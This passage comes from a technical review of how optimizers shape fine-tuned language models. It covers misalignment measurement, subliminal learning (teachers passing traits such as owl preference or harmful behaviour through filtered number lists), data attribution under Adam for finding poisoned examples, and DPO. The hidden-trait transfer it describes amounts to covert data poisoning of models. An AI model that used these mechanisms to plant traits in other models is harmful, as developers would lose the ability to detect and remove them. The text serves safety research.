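When two runs were compared on 320 questions, the one with the lower training loss scored at most 1.5 points out of 100 higher for alignment and 2.1 higher for harmlessness. Training loss predicted the alignment score well, with a correlation of 0.84. This agrees with Jason's finding that the learning rate matters only through the loss, although it comes from one model and one dataset.

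Changing the learning-rate schedule mainly changes the size of each step, while changing the optimizer also changes its direction. That may be why alignment at equal loss differed between optimizers in the sweep but not between schedules. Nobody has repeated the early-stopping experiments with several optimizers. If Lion's alignment falls faster than Muon's for the same drop in loss, a stopping point that is safe for Muon could be too late for Lion.

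### Problems with the usual measure

The same 320-question experiment also shows that small tests can mislead. On 24 standard questions, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found apparent differences of 16 to 17 points between schedules, which they attribute to the small number of questions. The choice of questions also affects the measured rate of misalignment. Betley and colleagues' GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked after the experiment, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

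The measured misalignment rate also depends on how answers are judged. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored identical answers with different judges and slightly different rules for borderline scores, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Using a single judge for every run would avoid this variation, but the choice of judge could still raise or lower the ratio between two optimizers. The ratio of seven is therefore less reliable than the order of the optimizers.

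Some of the measured misalignment may also have little to do with harmful training data. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and fine-tuning on scatological answers gave 4.52%. They also warn that the usual tests do not clearly separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so an optimizer that damages a model's abilities could look as if it had made the model malicious.

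Discarding incoherent answers doesn't solve that problem, because if two optimizers damage coherence differently, researchers will be comparing them on different subsets of answers. Fine-tuning reduced the share of coherent answers in every model in Domingues and colleagues' experiments, by as much as 26.5 percentage points.

Domingues and colleagues instead measured eight kinds of behaviour separately and compared each model with its original version. They used 3,202 test items, excluding for each model those within its fine-tuning domain. The usual misalignment rate correlated strongly with the overall amount of change (0.84) but poorly predicted which behaviours changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result. The rate explained only 28% of the variation in deception,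 the lowest share for any behaviour they singled out. A model fine-tuned with Muon could therefore have become more deceptive despite a low misalignment rate.

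## Does subliminal learning depend on the optimizer?

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from outputs that never mention it. A developer can read insecure code or bad medical advice and remove it from the training data, but these outputs contain nothing obvious to remove.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, they used a system prompt (instructions that a model reads before a conversation) to tell the teacher to love owls. They then had the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and filtered out every completion that contained anything other than numbers. The student, a copy of the same model without the prompt, also preferred owls after fine-tuning on the numbers. Harmful behaviour can pass between models in the same way, and developers often train models on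 other models' outputs.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher that loved cats. The students named the cat as their favourite animal 67.7% of the time on average, up from 2.0% before training.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and a few spare outputs that aren't used in its training loss. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and is trained to match only the spare outputs, on images of noise. Although the student is never trained on digit images or labels, it classifies more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

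### The one-step theorem

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why the shared starting point matters. Zhang and Chen (2026) restate its core in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Teacher and student both start at weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher to θ₀ + d. The Jacobian J is a matrix of the rates at which each output the student imitates changes with each weight. If d is small, training changes the teacher's outputs by about Jd.

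Suppose the student minimizes half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At θ₀ the gradient of this loss is −JᵀJd, so an SGD step with learning rate η is

Δθ = ηJᵀJd.

The inner product of this step with the teacher's displacement is

d · Δθ = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's displacement, whatever inputs it trains on, and it moves partly along it unless Jd is zero.

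Now suppose the teacher reached θ₀ + d by one SGD step of its own, with learning rate α, on a loss with gradient g. Then d = −αg, and the student's step changes the teacher's loss by

g · Δθ = −(η/α)‖Jd‖².

The student's loss, measured with the teacher's loss function, falls or stays the same. If that function gives a low loss to models that prefer owls, the student's preference for owls increases slightly, even though it trained only on numbers.

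The result still holds if the student matches probabilities instead of raw outputs, because the extra matrix this puts between Jᵀ and J has no negative eigenvalues. When the student trains on sampled numbers, as language models do in these experiments, the result applies to its average step. Filtering the samples disturbs the step further.

The guarantee also allows the effect to be zero. Zhang and Chen trained networks on digits and pictures of clothing, then trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. They then trained the student to match the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. In a narrow fully connected network, the student confused the clothes about 41% as often as the teacher did. In two convolutional networks, the student picked up almost none of the confusion, even though it started from the same weights as the teacher.

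Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the owl experiment. A system prompt changes the teacher's outputs without changing its weights, so there is no displacement d. But Blank and colleagues found that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding a fixed vector to the activations is equivalent to changing a bias term, which is a kind of weight, so a prompted teacher may behave approximately as if its weights had moved by some d.

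### When the student does not use SGD

The theorem assumes plain gradient descent. The following extension to preconditioned steps is a new calculation and not part of the published theorem.

Let the teacher's step be d = −αDg, where D is a diagonal preconditioner with positive entries, and let the student use the same D. The student's step is then Δθ = ηDJᵀJd. Since g = −D⁻¹d/α, the two preconditioners cancel:

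g · Δθ = −(η/α) dᵀD⁻¹DJᵀJd = −(η/α)‖Jd‖².

To first order, the student's step still never raises the teacher's loss. But its Euclidean inner product with the teacher's movement d can be negative, so a negative value would not rule out that the student had acquired the trait.

If the teacher's and student's preconditioners differ, they no longer cancel. For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, with Jacobian J = (1, 0.1). A teacher trained with SGD on a loss with gradient (−1, 5) moves along d = (1, −5), which raises its output. An SGD student imitating this teacher takes a step of η(1, 0.1), which changes the teacher's loss by η(−1 + 0.5) = −0.5η. A student using a sign step moves by η(1, 1) instead, which raises the teacher's loss by 4η. Its output still moves towards the teacher's, so the student gets better at imitation while losing the trait.

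Using Adam for both models does not restore the guarantee. In the low-noise limit, each model takes sign steps based on its own gradient, so each has its own preconditioner. With the same gradient of (−1, 5), a sign-step teacher moves along (1, −1), which still raises its output, so the student again moves along (1, 1) and raises the teacher's loss by 4η.

LoRA can also give the student a different preconditioner from the teacher's. An adapter starts with one thin matrix, B, at zero and the other, A, at random values. The first SGD step changes only B, so a weight matrix with gradient G moves in the direction −GAᵀA instead of −G. The teacher has the same preconditioner, AᵀA, only if it trained an adapter with the same A.

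Transfer may still usually occur without a guarantee. For a teacher and student both trained with SGD, the theorem multiplies each weight's movement in the teacher by its movement in the student and shows that the sum of these products is never negative. A preconditioner rescales the products by different amounts. It can make the sum negative only if it favours the products for weights that move in opposite directions in the two models, as the sign step does in the example. If the rescaling is unrelated to which weights these are, the sum tends to stay positive.

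Experiments with digits suggest that the gradients of the imitation loss and the digit loss usually stay positively aligned under Adam. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained both teacher and student with Adam for five passes over their data, whereas the theorem covers only a single step. The students averaged 55% accuracy on digits over 100 runs. The cosine between the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps, but it averaged only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction.

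Kitkana and Arora then compared the imitation gradient with the gradient for classifying digits and, whenever the two agreed, removed the part they shared from the imitation gradient. Digit accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, but the student imitated the spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the small alignment between the gradients causes the transfer. It tests the theory less exactly under Adam, because they measured and edited the gradient before Adam rescaled it. They also did not change the steps where the gradients conflicted, and those steps would lower digit accuracy by themselves.

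In these small networks SGD works too. Blank and colleagues reproduced the digit experiment with plain SGD. The disagreement is about language models.

### The dispute over SGD

Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimizer. They fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA on 10,000 number lists for two passes, changing only the optimizer. With plain SGD, Qwen did not pick up the teacher model's love of cats, even after they adjusted the learning rate so that SGD and Adam ended with similar training losses.

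The researchers think a small share of the adapter's parameters, which have very large gradients, interferes with subliminal learning under SGD. The teacher's numbers push the student's activations weakly but consistently along the steering vector, and the few large gradients drown out this push. To test this, they ran Adam for one pass, recorded its scale for each parameter, and used those fixed scales in a new SGD run. In a cruder version, they kept individual scales only for the tenth of parameters with the largest gradients and gave the rest one common scale. The trait still passed to the student, even when they left that tenth untrained. In this account, the trait can pass under SGD if those few parameters are held back, without Adam's continual adjustment of the others.

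Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about SGD at about the same time, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three passes over 10,000 number lists. Models trained with SGD or Muon picked up the trait about as well as those trained with AdamW, and reached similar training losses. Their two-sentence description of this test gives no learning rate for SGD, and Blank and colleagues say they could not reproduce the result.

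Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the most systematic sweep of learning rates in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used Pythia-160M, a small model without chat training, and made two teachers by fine-tuning one copy to prefer dogs and another to prefer lions. Each student trained on 10,000 of a teacher's number lists for 20 passes, using either AdamW or SGD without momentum. For each optimizer, they tried learning rates ranging from values that barely changed the model to values that damaged it. They chose the best rate using one set of questions, measured the preference on another, and compared every student with a control trained on numbers from the original model. With LoRA, students trained with SGD picked up both preferences at least as strongly as those trained with AdamW, but SGD's best learning rate was several hundred times larger.

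*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) returned to Qwen and found that subliminal learning with SGD also requires enough distinct data. It compared two SGD runs of 4,500 steps each, both with rank-8 LoRA. The student that saw 100,000 different number lists acquired the love of cats. The student that saw 10,000 lists repeated 30 times did not, although a student trained with AdamW on the same repeated data did.

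| Study | Model and teacher | SGD with LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | No transfer from 10,000 lists | No transfer |
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | Similar to AdamW with 10,000 lists | No transfer |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia-160M, fine-tuned | At least as strong as AdamW with 10,000 lists | Transfer with SGD, none with AdamW |
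| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | Transfer from 100,000 lists, none from 10,000 repeated | None from 25,800 lists, strong from 500,000 |

### What the dispute shows

Subliminal learning does not require an adaptive optimizer. Three groups have seen it in language models trained with plain SGD. In a fourth study, *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026), the teacher got its bias from a trained steering vector instead of a prompt, and SGD also passed on that bias, according to Tang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues.

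The gap between the best learning rates is about what one would expect from the step lengths. A rank-8 adapter on every linear layer of Pythia-160M has about 1.2 million trainable parameters. If Adam moves each of them by between 0.2η and η, where η is the learning rate, its step has a length between roughly 220η and 1,100η. Tang and colleagues clipped gradients to a length of 1, so an SGD step could be no longer than η. SGD therefore needed a learning rate several hundred times larger to move the adapter as far. An experimenter who replaces Adam with SGD but keeps a typical Adam learning rate will hardly train the student.

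Blank and colleagues also made a matched-loss comparison, but the trait accounts for very little of the loss here. When they added the teacher's steering vector to the untrained model, its loss on the teacher's numbers fell only from 0.727 to 0.682 per token. A student could lower its loss as much in other ways, for example by memorizing particular lists. Feng and colleagues found that students training repeatedly on 10,000 lists could reproduce them within a few passes and soon stopped improving on new lists, while their preference for cats kept rising slowly for 40 passes. Two students can therefore have the same loss and very different amounts of the trait.

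So a failure under SGD is convincing only if the experimenter has tried more data and raised the learning rate until the model starts to break. Large gradients may still explain why SGD is harder to use. As with rare classes, a learning rate high enough for the weights with small gradients may be too high for those with large ones, depending on the model and the data. That fits Feng and colleagues' result on repeated data, where AdamW succeeded and SGD did not. Blank and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that adaptive scaling helps, but not the stronger claim that it is necessary.

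It is still unclear why Nief and colleagues succeeded with SGD on 10,000 lists and three passes, while Feng and colleagues failed with the same model and ten times as many passes. The data could explain the difference. Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation between their runs came from the random seed used to generate the numbers, and much less from the seed used in training. Lists generated by two different groups may therefore carry signals of different strength.

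The prompt used to test a student can also hide the trait. In Nief and colleagues' tests, a rank-8 student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named cats in 39.0% of answers when that prompt was present and 2.6% when the system prompt was empty. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

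Nief and colleagues made the same learning-rate mistake with LoRA rank. They compared ranks at one shared learning rate, found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks, and called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues reproduced that curve, then tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. The lowest ranks needed much larger learning rates. With each rank tuned, transfer was no longer weak at low ranks and fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256.

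Neither switching to SGD nor using LoRA is a defence against subliminal learning. LoRA reduced forgetting and the loss of refusals in several of the experiments described earlier, but it makes subliminal learning stronger. After training on 25,800 lists from Feng and colleagues' cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 LoRA student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Penalising large adapter weights had a similar effect. With a well-chosen penalty, a rank-256 student acquired the trait about as strongly as a rank-8 student without one. Feng and colleagues suggest that the trait is a simple change to the model, so anything that discourages complicated solutions favours it.

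### Full fine-tuning

The last column of the table is the hardest to explain. Under full fine-tuning, Tang and colleagues found that AdamW transferred neither animal preference at any of eight learning rates, while SGD transferred both, though more weakly than with LoRA. AdamW's failure can't be explained simply by it changing the model too little, because at one of its learning rates it raised the loss on general text at least as much as SGD did at its best rate, and the student still showed no preference.

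The one-step theorem may explain this. An SGD student that trains all its weights never takes a first step against the teacher's displacement, but this isn't guaranteed for an AdamW student. Tang and colleagues' teachers were fine-tuned, so they have a real displacement d, and one could measure how far each student moves along it during training.

A second possibility is that SGD has some of the same effect as LoRA. In Jason's experiments on emergent misalignment, SGD concentrated its changes in fewer directions than the other optimizers did. If full fine-tuning with SGD also changes each matrix mainly along a few directions, it would resemble low-rank training, which makes the trait more likely to be passed on. But Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on large datasets passed on the trait without producing such low-rank changes, so these changes cannot be the only way it is passed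 on.

Both explanations allow transfer with AdamW under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues obtained strong transfer with 500,000 lists. Tang and colleagues report that Morgulis and Hewitt also saw transfer with Adam when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector. A developer who trains every weight on a large set of another model's outputs is closer to those conditions than to an experiment with 10,000 examples.

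At the chosen learning rates, Tang and colleagues' students that acquired the trait also became much worse at predicting general text. Their loss rose by about 1 to 4, which multiplies perplexity by about 3 to 55. One of the five SGD students that learned to prefer dogs under full fine-tuning predicted text no better than a model that uses only token frequencies. These runs show that transfer with SGD is possible, but few developers would keep a model that had degraded this much. Feng and colleagues counted only students that still wrote coherent text, so their SGD result is more relevant to practice.

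### Transfer without a shared start

The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, and early evidence suggested that transfer requires this too. Cloud and colleagues reported cases where transfer failed between models that started from different weights. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen models of four other sizes on the 7-billion-parameter teacher's numbers, the rate of naming cats changed by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points, compared with a rise of 65.7 points in students of the teacher's size.

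Tang and colleagues have since found transfer, though usually weak, between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much those students exceeded their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
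|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

These results come from large sweeps of training settings, and a few students did far better than the median. The largest gain between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points. A shared start therefore makes transfer much stronger and more reliable, but it isn't strictly necessary. Transfer was also weaker than expected between models whose main difference at the start of pretraining was leftover Adam state.

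Some of the signal may be simple enough to pass between different models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with artificial ones, drawing each number independently with the frequency at which it came first in the teacher's lists. In Pythia, students of the same model as the teacher still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference. If two models associate some of the same numbers with the same words, number frequencies could carry a weak preference between them, and a theorem about small steps from a common starting point would not cover this transfer. In OLMo, however, the artificial lists preserved only 5% to 36% of the effect. In larger chat models, Cloud and colleagues and a later group found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

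Tang and colleagues found a different pattern in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Preferences passed between different models, and pairs that shared a starting point had no consistent advantage. The teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, even when no animal appears in the text, and removing 43 such tokens from the loss greatly reduced the transfer. Much of this signal is therefore less hidden than the one in the number lists.

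Tang and colleagues compared SGD with AdamW only when teacher and student were the same model. The theorem does not cover different models, because the teacher's displacement constrains the direction of the student's gradient only when both share a starting point. It remains open whether SGD would strengthen or weaken transfer between different models.

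## Can the influence of training data be traced when the optimizer has memory?

Data attribution estimates how a model would behave if its developers had left some training data out. It tries to find influential examples that people can't identify by reading, such as the number lists that gave a student model a preference for owls. A developer who discovers a harmful behaviour could use it to find poisoned examples, remove them and retrain. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) also hope to use it for debugging models and for unlearning, which means removing the effect of particular data from a trained model.

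### The formula for SGD

Suppose SGD takes a step on one training example with gradient g, and let s be the gradient of the loss on a test example. The usual first-order rule gives

change in the test loss ≈ −η (s · g).

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, adds up the products η(s · g) over checkpoints saved during training. To trace a harmful answer, one would use it as the test example. The training examples with the highest totals did most to make the answer likely. Pruthi and colleagues used TracIn to find mislabelled data.

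Batches don't make influence harder to trace under SGD, because its step is linear in the gradient. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *LESS* that every score is divided by the batch size, so the ranking of the examples stays the same.

### Why the formula fails for Adam

Under Adam, each example's effect on a step depends on the rest of its batch, so the step can't be split into a sum of separate contributions. Suppose a batch holds two examples whose gradients for one weight are 3 and −1. SGD averages the gradients and moves the weight by −η, of which −1.5η comes from the first example and +0.5η from the second. A sign step also moves the weight by −η. Removing the second example leaves the sign step unchanged, but removing the first reverses it, a change of 2η, so the two effects don't add up to the step.

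An example's influence also depends on earlier batches. The same gradient produces a smaller step after a period of large gradients, because they have raised v. Adam also spreads each gradient's effect over later steps, as does SGD with momentum. With β₁ = 0.9 and v held steady, a tenth of a gradient's total effect comes on its own step and about half within the first seven steps. A score that counts only the step on which the model saw the example therefore misses nine tenths of the effect. This does little harm to a ranking of examples if the test gradient hardly changes over those steps, because every score is then too small by the same factor.

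*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the optimizer changes the value of a training example. The measure was the Shapley value, which averages the improvement from adding an example over many subsets of the data. When estimated by retraining, the values under SGD and Adam had a correlation of only 0.06. Part of the disagreement may be noise, because estimates from random subsets vary.

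### Scores that include Adam's rescaling

One repair replaces Adam with sign steps. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied fine-tuning in the kernel regime, where the gradients of the model's outputs stay nearly fixed. Under SGD, a step on one input then changes the output for another in proportion to the inner product of their two gradients. This product is called the neural tangent kernel. For sign steps, they proved that the correct kernel is

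K(test, train) = ∇f(test) · sign(∇f(train)),

where f is the model's output. The output changes by about −η times this kernel, times the sign of the slope of the training loss with respect to the output.

Unlike the SGD kernel, this kernel is not symmetric. Suppose two examples, A and B, have loss gradients (3, 0.1) and (1, −2). Their inner product is 2.8, so under SGD, training on either lowers the loss on the other. A sign step on B lowers the loss on A by 2.9η, but a sign step on A raises the loss on B by η.

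The theorem describes sign steps in the kernel regime with one example per batch, and it applies to Adam only early in training at a small learning rate. In Malladi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning with sign steps performed about as well as with Adam. But they cite work by Littwin and Yang showing that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

Xia and colleagues kept Adam's actual running averages, m and v. They first trained a LoRA adapter briefly on a random 5% of the data, then used the resulting m and v to calculate the step Adam would take on each candidate example. They scored each example by the cosine between that step and the test gradient, weighted by the learning rate and summed over four checkpoints. They then trained Llama-2-7B on the highest-scoring 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples. In the comparison below, the initial training used all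 the data.

| How the examples were chosen | Average score on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| At random | 46.0 |
| Sign-step scores | 47.8 |
| SGD scores | 49.7 |
| Adam scores | 50.5 |

Adam's scores were best on average, but SGD's were slightly better on one of the three benchmarks. *OptiSelect* (2026) therefore overstates the result by calling Adam-aware selection consistently better. The sign-step scores did worse than the SGD scores, so discarding gradient sizes can do more harm than ignoring Adam. The experiment tests only whether the chosen data are useful for training, not whether removing a high-scoring example would change the model as predicted.

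Calculating the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor. *dattri-LLM* (2026) explains that each Adam score also needs the optimizer state from the step at which the model used the example, so a developer has to calculate the score during training or save the state. Attribution methods often compress gradients by random projection to save memory. Adam's division has to happen before the projection, because the projection mixes the coordinates.

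Ding and colleagues calculate influence scores while training runs, treating the earlier optimizer state as fixed. On single steps under Adam, their scores correlated with the true effects at 0.999, compared with 0.84 for SGD-based scores. The abstract's much lower figure for SGD-based scores, 0.11, seems to come from comparing separate training runs. A faster approximation correlated with the full calculation at 0.98, kept about 95% of normal training speed on a 124-million-parameter model, and used almost no extra memory.

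They also tested whether the scores could find the source of a text. They trained a small language model on about 1,000 passages, then paraphrased one and ranked all the passages by their influence on the paraphrase. On average, the original ranked 7th with Adam scores, 150th with SGD scores, and between first and second with a simple keyword search. Adam scores beat the keyword search only when the wording differed more. For a heavy paraphrase, the original ranked 97th with Adam scores, 170th with keywords and 193rd with SGD scores. Safety investigators are more likely to face cases like the heavy paraphrase, because a training example can cause a behaviour without sharing any words with it.

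### Following an effect to the end of training

A one-step score leaves out the effect of later training steps. Under SGD, each later step multiplies a small difference in the weights by approximately I − ηH, where I is the identity and H is the Hessian of that batch's loss. Multiplying these matrices together carries the effect of a removed example to the end of the run. Under AdamW, removing an example also changes m and v, so the calculation has to carry forward three linked differences, in the weights, m and v.

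Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived this version for AdamW in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They checked it by retraining without one example at one step and measuring the final loss. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and true effects in models trained with AdamW, at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
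|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW formula did better in every setting, but it is far from reliable for the instruction-tuned model. It treats each change as small and linear, and its errors grow with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. Even the higher learning rate for Llama is below the 2 × 10⁻⁵ that Qi and colleagues used when they measured the drop in refusals. The running time grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does for the SGD version.

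MAGIC differentiates exactly through the whole training run, with Adam's m and v as part of the state. It works backwards from the test loss, reloading or recomputing the state at each step. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets containing 1% of the training data and compared MAGIC's predicted test losses with the true ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B fine-tuned with LoRA. The best existing method reached 0.25 on the image classifier, and existing methods did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

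These correlations can't be compared with those of Deng and colleagues, who removed single examples. They also depend on fixing the starting weights and data order, so they describe a single run. The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. The effect of poisoned examples that all push the model the same way could be harder to predict than that of a random set of the same size, because their combined effect may be too large for a linear prediction.

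MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it has to repeat the calculation for every test example. That may be acceptable for one serious incident but not for routine checks on thousands of answers. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change to the data changes the result gradually, and many standard training recipes are not smooth. Training for a few hundred steps before applying MAGIC can fix this, but MAGIC then can't trace the influence of the data used in those steps.

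### What Adam's memory carries

*Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) applied a similar calculation to subliminal learning. The main experiments used LoRA and AdamW to train Qwen2.5-0.5B for a few steps on numbers from a teacher model biased toward owls, then continued training without that teacher's data. Matched control runs used numbers from an unbiased teacher.

In one run, Xu divided the owl data's effect on later behaviour among the weights and Adam's two moments, m and v, as they stood 24 steps after the exposure. The first moment m accounted for 89.9%, the weights for 10.6% and v for −0.5%. These shares are signed, and large opposing effects within the weights could cancel, so the result does not show that m held nine-tenths of the information. With β₁ = 0.9, only 8% of a gradient's original contribution to m remains after 24 steps, so some of the difference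 in m probably came from later gradients, which differed because the weights already did. The split also varied across three runs of a small image network trained with AdamW, where m's share was 11%, 74% and 89%.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that m carries part of the effect. Xu copied only m from an owl run into its control run. This did not immediately change the control model's weights or outputs, but both began to change on the next steps, even though neither run was still seeing owl data. Copying both the weights and m reproduced nearly all of the difference between the runs. In nine runs covering preferences for cats, red and oaks, copying both left an average of less than 1% of the squared difference in behaviour unexplained for each trait. Copying only the weights left 26% to 33% unexplained, and copying only m left about 30%. Copying both also gave the best match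 to the changes inside Llama-3.2-1B.

Later training can determine whether the effect is positive or negative. Xu started from the same stored difference and ran three specially built continuations of eight steps each. Averaged over seven seeds, the difference changed the log-probability of the owl answer relative to an alternative by −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658. In 12 runs of Llama-3.2-1B, the averages were −0.131, −0.017 and +0.090. Xu designed these continuations using the direction of the measured preference, so the results show what is possible rather than what usually happens.

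Ordinary continuations are more informative. With six random data orders for each of seven Qwen seeds, the owl data raised the preference in 29 cases and lowered it in 13. Carrying the difference in weights, m and v forward through all eight steps predicted the sign of the change every time. Carrying it through only four steps predicted the sign less accurately than simple baselines did. An example's influence therefore can't be fully known until the rest of training is known, which is a problem for any method that scores data in advance.

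Xu's models had at most 1.1 billion parameters, and the continuations lasted 16 steps or fewer in the main experiments on behaviour. In Llama, the effect appeared in log-probabilities but not in generated text. This kind of storage is also not specific to subliminal learning. In one comparison, a random gradient of the same size changed the owl preference in chat by 0.082, compared with 0.068 for the real owl signal. The experiments show that m can carry a disturbance past the end of the data that caused it, but not that this is why traits survive in long training runs. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) also treats the weights, m and v as a single state and tracks how a disturbance from one batch affects later losses.

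### The order of the data

Memory also makes batch order matter more. To first order in η, SGD's total movement is −η times the sum of the gradients, whatever order the batches come in. Shuffling the same batches changes the result only by an amount proportional to η², because each step slightly changes the gradients that follow.

With momentum, shuffling the batches changes the final weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate η, because a gradient's effect depends on its position in the order. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculated this effect for Adam over a window of 16 steps with β₁ = 0.9. By the end of the window, the first gradient has had about 82% of its full effect and the last only 10%.

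Sweeney saved the complete state of a Pythia-1B run and replayed the same batches in different orders at several learning rates. The variance between orders grew as the learning rate η to the power 1.83 for AdamW, 2.00 for SGD with momentum and 4.00 for plain SGD. Halving the learning rate cuts this variance by a factor of 16 under plain SGD but only about 3.6 under AdamW. Momentum alone lowers the exponent from 4.00 to 2.00, so Adam's rescaling is not the main reason for AdamW's lower exponent. Muon's exponent was 1.56 in a separate set of runs, and Lion's result was inconclusive.

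The noise can be large enough to mislead an experimenter. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 AdamW steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffles of each. A comparison based on one shuffle per mixture ranked the mixtures incorrectly 33% of the time at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and 44% of the time at 2 × 10⁻⁴. The true differences in loss were only about 0.001, so this matters mainly for close comparisons. The test did not include SGD, so it doesn't show how much of the noise came from the optimizer's memory.

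The theory covers short windows, and reshuffling between windows can average out the effect of data order. This effect also disappears in continuous-time models of Adam that shorten its memory, measured in steps, as the learning rate grows. A proof based on such a model can therefore miss an order effect that occurs in real training.

### Weights without the optimizer state

Once training has ended, a model's behavior depends only on its weights, so m and v no longer matter. They do matter if training continues from the saved state, because a disturbance stored in m can change later updates, and a safety test of the weights cannot detect it. Theorems that start from the weights alone, including the one-step theorem about subliminal learning, do not cover this case.

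Resetting the optimizer removes the updates stored in m that have not yet been applied to the weights. Xu cites an experiment by Vasileios Sevetlidis and George Pavlidis in which the memory effect collapsed after a reset. But a reset does not undo changes already made to the weights. In Xu's runs with the oak preference, the full effect on log-probability was 0.0152. Replacing m with the control run's m left an effect of 0.0092, or about 61% of the full effect.

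The timing of a reset also matters, because with β₁ = 0.9, less than 1% of a gradient's contribution to m remains after 44 steps. A reset long after the harmful data would therefore remove almost none of that data's direct trace. A full reset also clears v and restarts the bias correction, so Adam's next step is a sign step, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. Lowering the learning rate first makes that step smaller, but it is still a sign step.

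Resetting the optimizer state between training stages makes attribution in the next stage easier, because that stage starts from a known state. It doesn't help trace a behaviour back to the earlier stage. Xia and colleagues had to use SGD scores when they worked directly from the released Llama-2 weights, because the optimizer state from pretraining was not available. Developers who want to compute Adam-based scores for an earlier stage need to save m and v with its checkpoints, which takes about three times the storage of the weights alone if all three use the same precision.

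## Do results about preference training hold for Adam?

The best-known method of preference training is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It compares the model with a frozen reference model, usually a copy made just before preference training. For each answer in a pair, take the log-probability under the trained model minus the log-probability under the reference model. The margin Δ is this number for the preferred answer minus the same number for the rejected one. The loss is

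−log σ(βΔ),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and β is a positive constant, often 0.1.

The loss falls as the margin grows, even if the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected answer's falls by 25, the margin grows by 15.

### How a preferred answer loses probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement, and explain it using gradient flow. Let a be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and b the gradient of the rejected answer's. When the model trains on a single pair, DPO moves the weights along a − b, so the preferred answer's log-probability changes at the rate

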